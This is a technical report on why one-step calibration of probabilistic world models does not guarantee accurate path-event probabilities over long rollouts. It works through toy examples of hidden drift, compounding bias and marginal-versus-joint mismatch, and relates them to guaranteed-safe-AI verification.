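# One-step calibration and the adequacy of long world-model rollouts

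## World models, rollouts and what it means for a forecast to be calibrated

A world model takes a system's current state and an action and returns a probability distribution over the next state. Engineers use world models to plan robot movements, to train controllers on simulated experience, and to estimate, before a machine is used near people, how often it will do something dangerous. Those estimates require simulating long futures, often thousands of steps, which a next-step model can do only by repeatedly taking its own predictions as input. One-step tests don't cover this feedback, so a model can pass all of them and still give badly wrong probabilities for events that depend on a whole run, such as a robot getting through the next thousand steps without a collision.

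### From a single step to a trajectory

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that organisms carry "working models" of their surroundings in their heads, and finds no consensus today on what a world model is or what it should predict. A functional definition is enough for questions of safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety literature, treats a world model as a predictive distribution over what comes next, conditional on the action. The survey covers only learned models, but the definition fits a hand-written physics simulator with random inputs just as well.

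For a delivery robot in a warehouse, the state s might hold the robot's position, its speed and the positions of the people nearby, and the action a is a steering and speed command. The world model is p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the current state and action. If the state leaves out something that matters, such as a person behind a shelf, the model may take the whole history of observations as input instead. Choosing what the model takes as input is difficult because two histories can be equivalent for predicting how well the robot does its job and still differ in the one variable that determines which action is safe.

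To produce whole futures the model needs three companions. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A starting distribution μ gives the probability of each initial state. The horizon H is the number of steps. One rollout then goes as follows:

1. Draw a starting state s₀ from μ, and set t = 0.
2. Draw an action aₜ from π(· | sₜ).
3. Draw the next state sₜ₊₁ from p(· | sₜ, aₜ).
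4. Add 1 to t. If t is still below H, go back to step 2.

No real state enters the calculation after s₀. Repeated many times, the procedure samples from the model's trajectory distribution, in which the probability (or density) of any particular trajectory is a product of one-step terms:

P(trajectory) = μ(s₀) × ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), with t running from 0 to H − 1.

*On the connections between PCTL and Dynamic Programming* (Ramponi, Chatterjee et al., 2009) states the standard result behind this formula, that a starting state and a one-step transition rule determine exactly one probability distribution over trajectories. A next-step predictor and a policy, together with a starting state, therefore determine the model's probability of a collision within a thousand steps, even if nobody computes it.

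The model's probability of a collision is easy to estimate by running many rollouts and counting the share that contain one. If that probability is 1%, 10,000 rollouts will estimate it with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. More rollouts reduce this error, but they don't bring the model's probability closer to the real one.

### Calibration

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2004), in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, call a method calibrated for yes-or-no events if a fraction p of the events to which it gives probability p happen. For a quantity such as a position, the simplest version of calibration is coverage, which means that the 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time, the 50% intervals 50% of the time, and so on.

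The probability integral transform (PIT) value lets us check all the intervals at once. It is the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome at or below the one observed. Suppose the model's forecast for the robot's next position along an aisle is a normal distribution with mean 2.00 metres and standard deviation 0.10. If the robot turns up at 2.05 metres, the PIT value is 0.69. If the forecasts are right, outcomes land in each tenth of the forecast distribution one time in ten, so a histogram of PIT values is flat. A U-shaped histogram often means that the forecasts are too narrow. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased. The histogram also shows coverage, since the central 90% interval contains the outcome exactly when the PIT value lies between 0.05 and 0.95.

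With discrete outcomes, such as the number of people in an aisle, PIT values bunch up even for a perfect forecast. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) uses the usual repair, which spreads each value at random over the jump in cumulative probability at the observed outcome. States with several components have no single natural ordering, as Thordis Thorarinsdottir points out in the survey *Forecasting* (2020), so "at or below" has no obvious meaning. Testers often check each component separately instead, but must then combine the results carefully. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) shows that a perfectly calibrated model with two independent components has both inside their 90% intervals only 81% of the time.

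A world model has one-step calibration when its next-state forecasts pass calibration checks in which the input is always the real current state. The tester inputs the recorded sₜ, compares the forecast with the recorded sₜ₊₁, then discards the forecast and uses the recorded sₜ₊₁ as the next input.

A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but tells people nothing beyond the long-run average. A forecaster who says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one is also calibrated. The two differ in sharpness, the statistical term for how concentrated forecasts are.

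Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated this contest 10,000 times. Each time, the simulation drew a weather state m from a standard normal distribution, then an outcome from a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knew m and forecast the second distribution. The "climatological" forecaster ignored m and always forecast the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Both produced flat PIT histograms. The ideal forecaster's 90% intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes and were 3.29 wide on average, while the climatological forecaster's covered 90.7% and were 4.65 wide. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) attributes this kind of difference entirely to the information each forecast is based on.

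A third forecaster chose at random each time among three faulty forecasts: one shifted up by half a unit, one shifted down by half a unit, and one too wide. The errors nearly cancelled when pooled, and the distribution of PIT values differed from uniform by at most 0.0032. This should worry anyone who tests world models, because a flat histogram is evidence about an average over situations, and the errors in particular situations can be large.

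Realistic-looking output is even weaker evidence. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested six video-generating models on scenes with known odds, such as a die roll, a roulette spin and a ball dropping through a board of pegs. Each model generated 32 clips per scene from an opening frame, and the researchers compared the outcomes with the odds. Individual clips often looked plausible, but the die landed on the same number in all 32 clips from Google's Veo 3.1, and in most models' clips the ball landed in the middle slots of the peg board far too often. Of the 44 pairings of model and scene with enough usable clips to test, 28 were significantly miscalibrated. The other 16 are unresolved, since 32 clips can reveal only large errors.

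### Noise in the world and uncertainty about the model

A forecast can be spread out for two different reasons. The result of a coin toss is uncertain even when we know the coin is fair. If somebody has bent the coin, we are also uncertain about how much the bend favours heads. A few thousand tosses would nearly remove this second uncertainty but would not reduce the first.

Machine-learning researchers call the first kind aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) describes the first as randomness in the process that generates the data and the second as lack of knowledge about that process. But *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) shows that researchers have used each term for several conflicting quantities, so this report uses the plainer terms "noise" and "model uncertainty".

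The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the choice of state. If the warehouse robot's state does not include how slippery the floor is, its skids look like noise. With a floor sensor, the model can predict much of that apparent noise. A one-step test measures only the total spread of the forecast, so it cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A rollout has to model them differently, because noise is drawn anew at every step while an unknown constant stays the same for the whole trajectory.

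### Events that depend on the whole path

Most safety requirements concern trajectories. For example, "no collision in the next thousand steps" is a path event, meaning that whether it holds depends on the whole sequence of states. Nearly all the path events that matter in practice come from three patterns, which *Algorithms for reachability problems on stochastic Markov reward models* (2021) defines as sets of trajectories. In the table, B and C are regions of the state space, and d(s, B) is the distance from state s to the edge of B, positive when s is inside B and negative when it is outside.

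| Path event | True when, within H steps | Warehouse example | Trajectory score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach B | some state lies in B | the robot gets to its charging dock | the largest d(sₜ, B) |
| Avoid B | no state lies in B | the robot never comes within half a metre of a person | the smallest −d(sₜ, B) |
| C until B | some state lies in B, and every earlier state lies in C | the robot keeps to marked lanes until it gets to the dock | the largest value, over t, of the smaller of d(sₜ, B) and the smallest earlier d(sⱼ, C) |

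For a world model under a fixed policy, the probability of an "until" event can be computed without sampling, at least when the state space is small enough. Ramponi and colleagues give the recursion. Let Vₖ(s) be the probability that the event comes true within k steps from state s. V₀ is 1 inside B and 0 elsewhere. Vₖ₊₁ is 1 for states in B, 0 for states outside both regions, and the average of Vₖ over the model's next states for the remaining states. After H passes, the answer is V_H. Each pass reuses the one-step model, so its errors can compound, and *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) found that calibration error generally grew with rollout length.

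The horizon has to be finite because, as Ramponi and colleagues also mention, a stochastic system will in general leave any bounded region at some point with probability 1 over an infinite trajectory. The probability that a robot never hits anything over an infinite horizon is therefore usually zero.

The 30% forecaster gets the probabilities of path events wrong. Suppose that three weeks in every ten are wet every day and the rest are completely dry. It still rains on 30% of days, so the daily forecast is still calibrated. Suppose also that seven wet days in a row flood the valley. A rollout of the forecaster's model draws a fresh 30% chance of rain each day, so it puts the probability of a wet calendar week at 0.3⁷, or about 1 in 4,600, when the true probability is 3 in 10.

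The last column of the table lists a trajectory score for each event. The score is computed from the whole trajectory, and its sign determines whether the event happened. For "avoid", the score is the closest approach to the forbidden region. These scores come from signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on signals over time, where they are called robustness. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) states that a positive score means the trajectory meets the requirement and a negative score means it does not. A score of exactly zero is inconclusive. *Data-Driven Verification under Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) notes that in a stochastic system the event is a yes-or-no random variable and the score is a real-valued one. The score carries much more information. If the closest approach was three metres in one set of fifty collision-free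 test runs and three centimetres in another, the yes-or-no results are identical but the scores differ. Because the score is a number, the model's rollouts also supply a forecast distribution for it, which can be checked using coverage and PIT values.

### Trajectory-level adequacy

If one-step calibration is too weak to rely on, we need another criterion. The closest formal precedent comes from engineers who compare two versions of a machine. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2020) defines two systems as conforming when, for the same input, their probabilities for each event in a named set differ by less than a constant c. In one test, the full model of a Toyota powertrain and its widely used simplified version did not conform on how long the air-to-fuel ratio takes to settle into its working range after start-up.

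Trajectory-level adequacy is the same comparison with the real system in place of one of the two models. A world model is adequate in this sense if its probabilities for named path events, at a named horizon, lie within a stated tolerance of the real ones. This requirement is much weaker than matching the real trajectory distribution in every respect, and it means little until five things are specified.

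1. The event, defined in terms of states. A model can be adequate for "reaches the dock" and hopeless for "comes within half a metre of a person".
2. The horizon. The probability of entering an unsafe region at some point can only rise as H grows, so agreement at 100 steps does not settle the matter at 1,000.
3. The policy. Different policies take the robot into different states, and the model may be good in some and poor in others. Planners that search the model for the best action are a hard case, because, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey of world-model safety, optimisation can favour exactly those actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.
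4. The starting distribution. Runs that begin in empty aisles at night are weak evidence about the morning shift.
5. The tolerance. One percentage point is fine for an event with a probability of 20%, and useless if the target is 1 in 10,000.

For safety, the tolerance matters mainly as a limit on how far the model underestimates the probability of a bad event E, such as a collision. Overestimates make robots too cautious and waste money, but underestimates get people hurt. The safety-relevant requirement is therefore P_real(E) ≤ P_model(E) + δ, where δ is the tolerance. A model that gives every bad event a probability of 1 meets this requirement with δ = 0 but is about as informative as the 30% forecaster, so the requirement is useful only when P_model(E) is also low enough to act on.

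### Why guaranteed safe AI depends on it

The research programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) relies especially heavily on this property. The paper argues that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for powerful AI systems, partly because testers can miss serious failures and partly because the inputs a system meets will drift over a long deployment. It proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to, in a form anyone can check. One of the specification languages the paper suggests is probabilistic computation tree logic, which is built from the "reach" and "until"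 patterns above. When a specification uses these patterns, the verifier bounds the probability of a path event.

The verifier's proof holds only relative to the world model. It covers the executions that the model generates, and if those differ from the real machine's, a flawless proof can still lead to a false conclusion about the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask that the model cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. Their formal definition also lets a world model return a set of distributions instead of a single one, so that the verifier can check the system against each. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough by arguing that every safety strategy rests on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

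That seems right to me as a defence of having a model, but it leaves open how large the model's error is over the horizon of the proof.

Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of a collision within the horizon is at most 1 in 100,000 in the model, and that the model is adequate for collisions with a tolerance of one percentage point. The bound for the real robot is the sum of the two, about 1 in 100. This is a thousand times weaker than the bound proved for the model.

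## How a model can be right at each step and wrong over a trajectory

The rain forecaster from the previous section badly underestimated the chance of a flood because its model ignored that rain in that valley comes in whole weeks. A model can also go wrong over a trajectory because a small error at each step feeds into the next, or because it gives the right distribution for each step on its own but gets the dependence between steps wrong. The examples below are small enough to solve by hand, so their errors don't come from running too few simulations.

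### Missing memory

In the hidden-drift example, a cart rolls along a very long track. At each step its position x changes by random noise plus a drift b:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + b + wₜ

The noise wₜ is drawn afresh at every step from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The drift depends on how the cart was loaded, so it stays the same throughout an episode but differs between episodes. Across episodes it is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The carts start at positions spread over many thousands of units of track, so we can infer almost nothing about a cart's drift from its position. If they all started at zero, a cart found far to the right would probably have a rightward drift.

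The world model takes only the current position as input. Among all carts at a given position, the next change in position is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 + 0.3² = 1.09. The model predicts exactly this distribution, so its PIT values are uniform and its intervals have the right coverage at every level. No other model with the same input could predict single steps noticeably better.

Over 100 steps, the noise contributes a variance of 100 to the cart's real displacement. The drift moves the cart by 100b, which has a standard deviation of 30 and so a variance of 900. The total variance is 1,000, which gives a standard deviation of 31.6. The model draws the whole change independently at every step, so a rightward drift at one step tends to cancel a leftward drift at another. The variance of the model's displacement is 100 × 1.09 = 109, and its standard deviation is 10.4. The chance of ending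 more than 30 units from the start is 34% for the real cart and 0.4% in the model.

The model's probability is just as inaccurate for the path event "at some point strays more than 30 units from the start". The real probability is at least 34%, since every cart that ends more than 30 units away has strayed that far. The model's probability is at most 0.8%, because a symmetric random walk is at most twice as likely to pass a given distance at some point as to end beyond it.

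Pastor and Stambaugh (2009), in *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?*, give the general formula. If each period's return has variance σ² around an unknown constant mean μ, the variance of the total over k periods is

kσ² + k² Var(μ)

The second term grows with the square of the horizon. In the hidden-drift example, the drift accounts for 8% of the variance at one step, half after 11 steps, and 90% after 100. Pastor and Stambaugh considered investors who have 206 years of stock returns and still do not know the average return exactly. By their rough calculation, this uncertainty raises the variance per year by about a quarter at a 50-year horizon. The same arithmetic applies in both cases, although the average return is a constant that nobody has measured precisely, while the cart's drift differs between episodes.

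Specialists in uncertainty have made the same mistake in simulations. Engineers use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions, to represent what they don't know about how a system moves. Each function drawn from it is one possible set of dynamics, which should stay fixed for a whole trajectory. In *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019) point out that established methods treat the function's values at successive steps as independent. They simulated the system xₜ₊₁ = 0.95xₜ + θ + wₜ, running 20,000 trajectories with a random offset θ that stayed constant and 20,000 with one redrawn at every step. The distributions for a single step are identical, but the redrawn offset gave a much narrower spread of trajectories. Both spreads level off because the factor of 0.95 keeps pulling the state back. Solving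 for the final variance shows that the constant offset contributes 39 times as much as the redrawn one.

*The Past Does Matter* (Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart, 2022) also found that earlier work on propagating uncertainty wrongly assumed that successive states are independent. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) attributes the problem to propagating uncertainty one step at a time, which implicitly ignores correlations between non-neighbouring states.

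We can fix this by adding the missing information to the model's input, namely the number of steps so far, n, and the displacement since the start. The best estimate of the drift is then the displacement divided by n + 11.1, where 11.1 is 1/0.3² and accounts for what we knew about drifts beforehand. A rollout that updates this estimate from its own simulated states reproduces the real trajectory distribution exactly. So does a rollout that draws the drift b once at the start and keeps it, which is the idea behind running each rollout with a single member of an ensemble of models.

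One-step training rewards a model very little for learning this. After 100 steps of history, the standard deviation of the best next-step forecast has fallen only from 1.044 to 1.004, a 4% improvement, and training can easily miss a gain that small or sacrifice it for another. A short memory doesn't help much either. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes a model that predicts each six-hour step from the last two states of the atmosphere, which is enough to show how fast something is changing. But a single noisy change in position gives too little information about the drift, so giving the cart model the last two positions as input would raise the standard deviation of its 100-step displacement only from 10.4 to 11.3, when the real figure is 31.6.

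Longer memories have their own drawbacks. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), recurrent networks, which compress the past into a fixed-size summary, gradually lose information about distant observations. Transformers can access the full history, but their computation grows with the square of its length.

### Small errors fed back

In the false-pull example nothing is hidden. The real state is a random walk that starts at zero, and each step adds noise with variance 1. The model has the right noise but multiplies the state by 0.99 first:

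- reality: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + wₜ
- model: xₜ₊₁ = 0.99xₜ + wₜ

When the real state is 10, the model's forecast is centred on 9.9, so it is off by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. Over episodes of 400 steps, the interval of one standard deviation either side of the forecast contains the outcome 67.8% of the time, when it should be 68.3%. A tester who only counted hits and misses would need roughly 37,000 transitions before this shortfall reached two standard errors. (A test designed to look for a pull towards zero would find it within a few episodes, but the tester would have to think of it.)

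The real variance grows by 1 at every step without limit. In a rollout, the model's variance at each step is 0.9801 times the previous variance, plus 1, so it never exceeds about 50. After 400 steps, the real standard deviation is 20 and the model's is 7.1. The chance of ending more than 25 units from zero is 21% in reality and 0.04% in the model, so the model underestimates it by a factor of about 500.

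The error takes many steps to become obvious. After 10 steps the two standard deviations are 3.16 and 3.02, so anyone who checked only ten-step rollouts would reasonably conclude that the model was good.

The pull towards zero does so much harm because it acts at every step, and each step starts from a state that earlier pulls have already moved. Errors in random directions would mostly cancel and act like a little extra noise.

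One-step coverage doesn't even show whether the model is too optimistic or too pessimistic. Suppose the model multiplies the state by 1.01 instead of 0.99. Its one-step forecasts are off by the same amount in the other direction, so the coverage is again 67.8%. But after 400 steps its standard deviation is 377, and it gives a 95% chance of ending beyond 25. The model that multiplies by 0.99 gives 0.04%, and the real probability is 21%.

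How much an error matters depends on the system's dynamics. A stable system shrinks disturbances, as when a pendulum with friction returns to rest after a push, while an unstable one enlarges them, as when a pencil balanced on its tip starts to lean and then falls. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the standard argument for forecasts without noise. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let L be the largest factor by which the model can stretch the gap between two states in one step. The error after the next step is at most L times the current error, plus ε. If L is 0.9, the error can never exceed 10ε, however long the rollout. After 100 steps, it can reach 100ε if L is 1, and almost 138,000ε if L is 1.1.

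The table applies the same idea to random systems like the one above. In every row, the model's multiplier is 0.01 too low and its noise is correct, so the one-step error for any given state is the same across rows.

| Real multiplier | Model's multiplier | Real standard deviation after 400 steps | Model's standard deviation | Model too narrow by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.155 | 1.147 | 0.7% |
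| 0.90 | 0.89 | 2.29 | 2.19 | 4% |
| 1.00 | 0.99 | 20.0 | 7.1 | 65% |
| 1.01 | 1.00 | 377 | 20.0 | 95% |

A stable model can still be unsafe. The false-pull model is stable, with L = 0.99, but badly wrong. The bound gives little protection because ε is not small everywhere. The model's error is 1% of the distance from zero, so it grows as the real state moves away from zero. Stability keeps errors small when the real system is also stable, but when only the model is stable, it damps out real excursions, which are often what a safety analysis is meant to find.

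Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested how a system's stability affects neural networks' prediction errors. They simulated linear systems with three state variables and varied the "pole", which corresponds to the multiplier in the table. For clearly stable systems, the errors soon levelled off. As the pole approached 1, accuracy fell quickly, and above 1 the errors grew too fast to compute. Changing the network's depth, layer size or amount of training data made little difference by comparison. Whether a training method produces reliable long rollouts can therefore depend on the system being modelled.

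Lambert and colleagues note that in most cases the levelling off happens only once the predictions are useless for control. They measured the average distance between predicted and actual states, not the probabilities of events, and a model can have a modest average error and still predict rare excursions very badly.

Feedback can also take a rollout into states where nobody has tested the model. Wang and colleagues observe that local errors are especially likely to alter later predictions when the simulated trajectory leaves the region covered by the training data. With the multiplier of 1.01, a typical rollout ends hundreds of units from zero, while the real system almost never gets beyond 80 in 400 steps. There is no data that far from zero, and a neural network could behave much more strangely there than a model that adds a 1% push away from zero at each step.

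### Right marginals, wrong joint

A marginal is the distribution of the state at one step, regardless of the states at other steps. A model can have the right marginal at every step and still have the wrong joint distribution, which is the distribution over whole trajectories.

Suppose that at each of 100 steps the robot has a 1% chance of being in an unsafe region. If the steps are independent, the chance that it is ever in the region is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the state never changes, the robot can be in the region only if it starts there, so the chance is 1%. The marginals are the same in both cases. In cases between these two, the chance depends on how long visits to the region last. The figures below assume that the chance of entering or leaving depends only on whether the robot is currently inside.

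| Average length of a visit | Chance of at least one visit in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| about 1 step (steps independent) | 63% |
| 5 steps | 19% |
| 20 steps | 6% |
| the whole trajectory (state never changes) | 1% |

The chance of a visit can be even higher than it is under independence. If every trajectory contains exactly one visit, which lasts one step and occurs at a random time, each step still has a 1% chance of being unsafe, but the chance of a visit is 100%. In general, we can conclude from the per-step probabilities only that the chance of a visit lies between the largest of them and their sum, which here are 1% and 100%.

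Marginals are enough to answer some questions. In all of these cases, the robot spends an average of one step in the unsafe region. That average may be all we need if harm builds up with exposure, as with radiation, but it is nearly useless if a single entry means a collision.

*Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result. For any two or more steps with continuous marginals, at least two joint distributions have those marginals but give different probabilities for path events. The proof uses Sklar's theorem, which splits any joint distribution into its marginals and a copula. The copula describes how the ranks of values at different steps are related, for example whether an unusually high value at one step tends to come with an unusually high value at the next. We can change the copula without changing the marginals.

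A model can give the correct distribution of the state at each of two steps and still give the wrong probability for an event that depends on both. For example, the probability that the state is in the top tenth of its distribution at one or both steps depends on how its ranks at the two steps are related. If the ranks are the same, the state is in the top tenth at both steps or neither, so the probability is 10%. If the ranks are independent, it is 19%. If they are opposite, so that the highest values at step 1 are followed by the lowest at step 2, the state is never in the top tenth at both steps, and the probability is 20%. This range widens as the number of steps grows.

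Even with a few reasonable extra conditions, the marginal distributions of a process at each moment do not always determine its joint distribution over time. *Faking Brownian motion with continuous Markov martingales* (2021) constructs a process that differs from Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, but has the same marginal at every moment. Like Brownian motion, it moves without jumps, its expected future value equals its current value, and the distribution of its future depends only on its current state. The construction is artificial and engineers are unlikely to encounter it, but it rules out any general theorem that these conditions and the marginals together determine the joint distribution.

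A more practical result by Gyöngy connects the problem to memory. As Larsson and Long (2025) explain in *Markovian projections for functionals of Itô semimartingales with jumps*, Gyöngy took a continuous process whose movements could depend on its entire past and replaced its drift and volatility at each moment with their averages over all trajectories in the same state at that time. The new process's movements depend only on the current state and time, but it has the same marginals as the original at every moment. Larsson and Long extend the result to processes with jumps.

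Suppose a world model moves in discrete steps. If its states have the right distribution at step t, and its transition from each state is the real average transition from that state at that step, then its states also have the right distribution at step t + 1. So if rollouts start from the right distribution, perfect one-step forecasts guarantee the right marginal distribution of states at every step, however long the rollouts are.

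The hidden-drift model is nearly an example. If the carts' starting positions have a standard deviation of 10,000, their positions after 100 steps have a standard deviation of 10,000.05 in reality and 10,000.01 in the model. No practical test of positions at step 100 could distinguish the two. The error shows up only when we compare each cart's final position with its own starting position, because that comparison uses positions from two different steps.

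Banks have run into this problem because some financial contracts pay out on path events. An ordinary call option pays according to the share price on one date, so the prices of such options at all levels determine the marginal for that date. An up-and-out call pays only if the price has stayed below a barrier throughout. Hirsa, Courtadon and Madan, in *The Effect of Model Risk on the Valuation of Barrier Options*, took a model of the S&P 500 index with jumps and changing volatility. They used its ordinary option prices to build a second model, in which volatility depends only on the current price and the date. The two models therefore agree on the marginals. For an up-and-out call with a barrier at 1,450 that pays the excess over 1,200, they gave these values:

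| Time to expiry | Original model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 44.17 | 26.00 |
| 6 months | 23.62 | 10.92 |
| 9 months | 15.24 | 5.49 |

The ratio between the two grows from 1.7 to 2.8 as the horizon lengthens. This comparison shows how much the values can differ between models with the same marginals, but not which value is closer to the truth, because neither model is the real market. Detlefsen and Härdle, in *Calibration Risk for Exotic Options in the Heston model*, cite an even larger gap from a 2004 study by Schoutens and colleagues, where models fitted to the same ordinary option prices differed by up to 200% on barrier options.

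Many machine-learning forecasters do not produce a joint distribution over future steps. Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed recent general-purpose forecasting models and found that two-thirds give only a single value, or the parameters of a marginal distribution, for each step. A user who wants the probability of ever crossing a threshold must then assume how the steps are related. The obvious choice is to multiply the per-step probabilities of staying safe, which assumes the steps are independent. When high values tend to follow high values, as they usually do with temperatures or vibrations, crossings cluster and the multiplication gives the wrong answer.

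Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *PathFM* that the best model by marginal scores was not the best by path scores. Their own model, also called PathFM, generates complete trajectories. Google's TimesFM-3 came first on both of their marginal benchmarks, and on one of these it scored 0.490, against 0.474 for the larger version of PathFM. On a benchmark of path scores, which covers quantities such as the maximum, the total and when a threshold is first crossed, PathFM scored 0.546 and TimesFM-3 0.487.

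Yao and colleagues designed the path benchmark themselves. TimesFM-3 doesn't generate trajectories, so they had to combine its marginals into trajectories, either by treating the steps as independent or by giving every step the same rank. They reported whichever did better overall. Some of the gap probably comes from these crude rules. But a user of TimesFM-3 would also have to choose a rule, and the model's excellent marginal scores wouldn't help them choose.

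A world model that generates rollouts always has a joint distribution over the steps, so its users never have to choose a rule for joining them. They can still be misled if they check the rollouts one step at a time. Comparing simulated and real positions at steps 10, 50 and 100 tests only the marginal distributions at those steps, though it looks like a thorough test of long-horizon behaviour.

### Which remedy for which mechanism

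The false-pull model needs a more accurate estimate of how one state leads to the next. More data will provide it if the class of models being fitted includes the true dynamics, but long horizons need a surprising amount. With 100 real episodes of 400 steps each, the standard error of the estimated multiplier is about 0.00035. A model whose multiplier is too low by that much estimates the chance of ending beyond 25 at 18%, when it is really 21%. Training on errors several steps ahead can help because it penalises the accumulated pull directly. Shortening the rollout and restarting it from a fresh observation works for a robot that replans every second, but not for estimating a risk over the next thousand steps. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* reviews several such methods and concludes that none eliminates compounding error. Adding memory would not help this model, because in the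 real system the current state already contains all the information the past holds about the next step.

More data would not improve the hidden-drift model, which already makes the best forecast its input allows. Training it on errors many steps ahead could make it worse. If training can adjust only the size of the noise, matching the real spread after 100 steps means raising the noise variance from 1.09 to 10. The one-step forecasts are then three times too wide, and after 10 steps the model's standard deviation is 10 when the real one is 4.4. This model needs a longer history as input, a sensor that measures the drift, or a drift drawn once per rollout.

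When the marginals are right and the joint distribution is wrong, the tester first has to switch to scoring whole trajectories, using the path events that matter. If the forecaster gives only marginals, it also has to be replaced with one that generates trajectories, or supplemented with a copula estimated from real sequences.

Another remedy corrects the probability of a single path event. *Mimicking an Itô process by a solution of a stochastic differential equation* (Brunick and Shreve, 2010) extends Gyöngy's result to quantities such as the highest value reached so far. If the averages that define the simpler process depend on this running maximum as well as on the current state, the simpler process matches the real joint distribution of the two at every moment. It therefore also gives the right probability that the process crosses a threshold by the horizon, since that depends only on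 the running maximum at that time. For the cart, this would mean adding the current displacement from the start and the largest displacement so far to the model's input, and fitting a separate transition rule for each step number. The model would then give the correct chance of ever straying beyond 30, even though it never represents the drift. However, the fitted averages hold only for the policy and starting distribution behind the data, and an event that depends on some other feature of the path would need its own addition to the state.

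## What has been measured on learned models

The models in the previous section were constructed to go wrong. Trained neural networks might do better, and researchers have compared one-step quality with long-run behaviour in several kinds of them. The studies below measured things such as where a long simulation spends its time or how often a planner reaches its goal. None compared a model's probability of a path event with the event's real frequency, so we have to work out case by case what each result implies for path events.

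### A chaotic system learned one step at a time

Edward Lorenz's 1963 equations describe convection in the atmosphere with three variables. They contain no noise but are chaotic, so two trajectories that start almost at the same point soon separate. Nearly all trajectories still settle onto the same butterfly-shaped set of states, called the attractor, and in the long run they all spend the same share of their time in any given part of it. A model that cannot follow a particular trajectory for long could still get those shares right.

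Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained networks on 10,000 points from one such trajectory in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?* The networks predict how fast the state is changing, which gives the state 0.01 time units later. On 8,000 further points, the networks' average error was below 5%. Park and colleagues then ran each network for 50,000 steps and compared the distribution of states it visited with the real one, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

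| Network type | Distance when trained on next states only | Distance when trained on derivatives as well |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 18.97 | 0.68 |
| Residual | 1.36 | 0.14 |
| Fourier | 10.54 | 1.31 |

The attractor is roughly 40 units wide, so a distance of 18.97 is enormous.

The derivatives in the last column describe how the next state changes when the current state changes slightly. A model with small one-step errors can still have very large errors in these derivatives. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a function of x changes its value by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 1. In a rollout, the derivatives determine whether each step enlarges or shrinks the errors from earlier steps.

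Lyapunov exponents summarise this effect by giving the average exponential rates at which tiny gaps between trajectories grow or shrink, with one exponent per dimension. The Lorenz system's exponents are about 0.9, 0 and −14.5. The fully connected network trained only on next states had exponents of 0.87, 0.01 and −4.8. It separates neighbouring trajectories at nearly the right rate but returns stray states to the attractor far too slowly. In one step, the real system removes about 13.5% of a displacement away from the attractor on average, and the network only 4.7%. A fresh error of size ε at every step would build up to about 7ε under the real dynamics and 21ε under the network's. With derivative matching, the third exponent was −14.54.

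Park and colleagues explain the improvement with a property called shadowing. In a chaotic system, even an excellent model soon diverges from the real trajectory that started from the same state. But for an idealised class of chaotic systems, if the model's values and derivatives are both accurate enough, each of its trajectories stays close to some real trajectory with a slightly different start. The model's long-run distribution is then right if that real trajectory is typical, which it may not be. They tested several tent maps, which stretch an interval and fold it back on itself. For a version with small repeated kinks, the true exponent is 0.32, but the network's was 0.50 even with derivative matching.

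Derivative matching also reduced the one-step error, which weakens the comparison. The best fully connected network had an error of 0.10% with it and 1.03% without, so some of the gain may come from better one-step accuracy. The residual networks are better evidence because their one-step error fell by only about half, from 1.31% to 0.69%, while the error in their exponents fell about a thousandfold. In a system with 127 variables, the best network with derivative matching got more than half of the first 64 exponents right to within 10%, and the best network without it got two. Park and colleagues calculated the true derivatives from known equations, but engineers seldom have them, and estimating them for a large real system can take a lot of computation.

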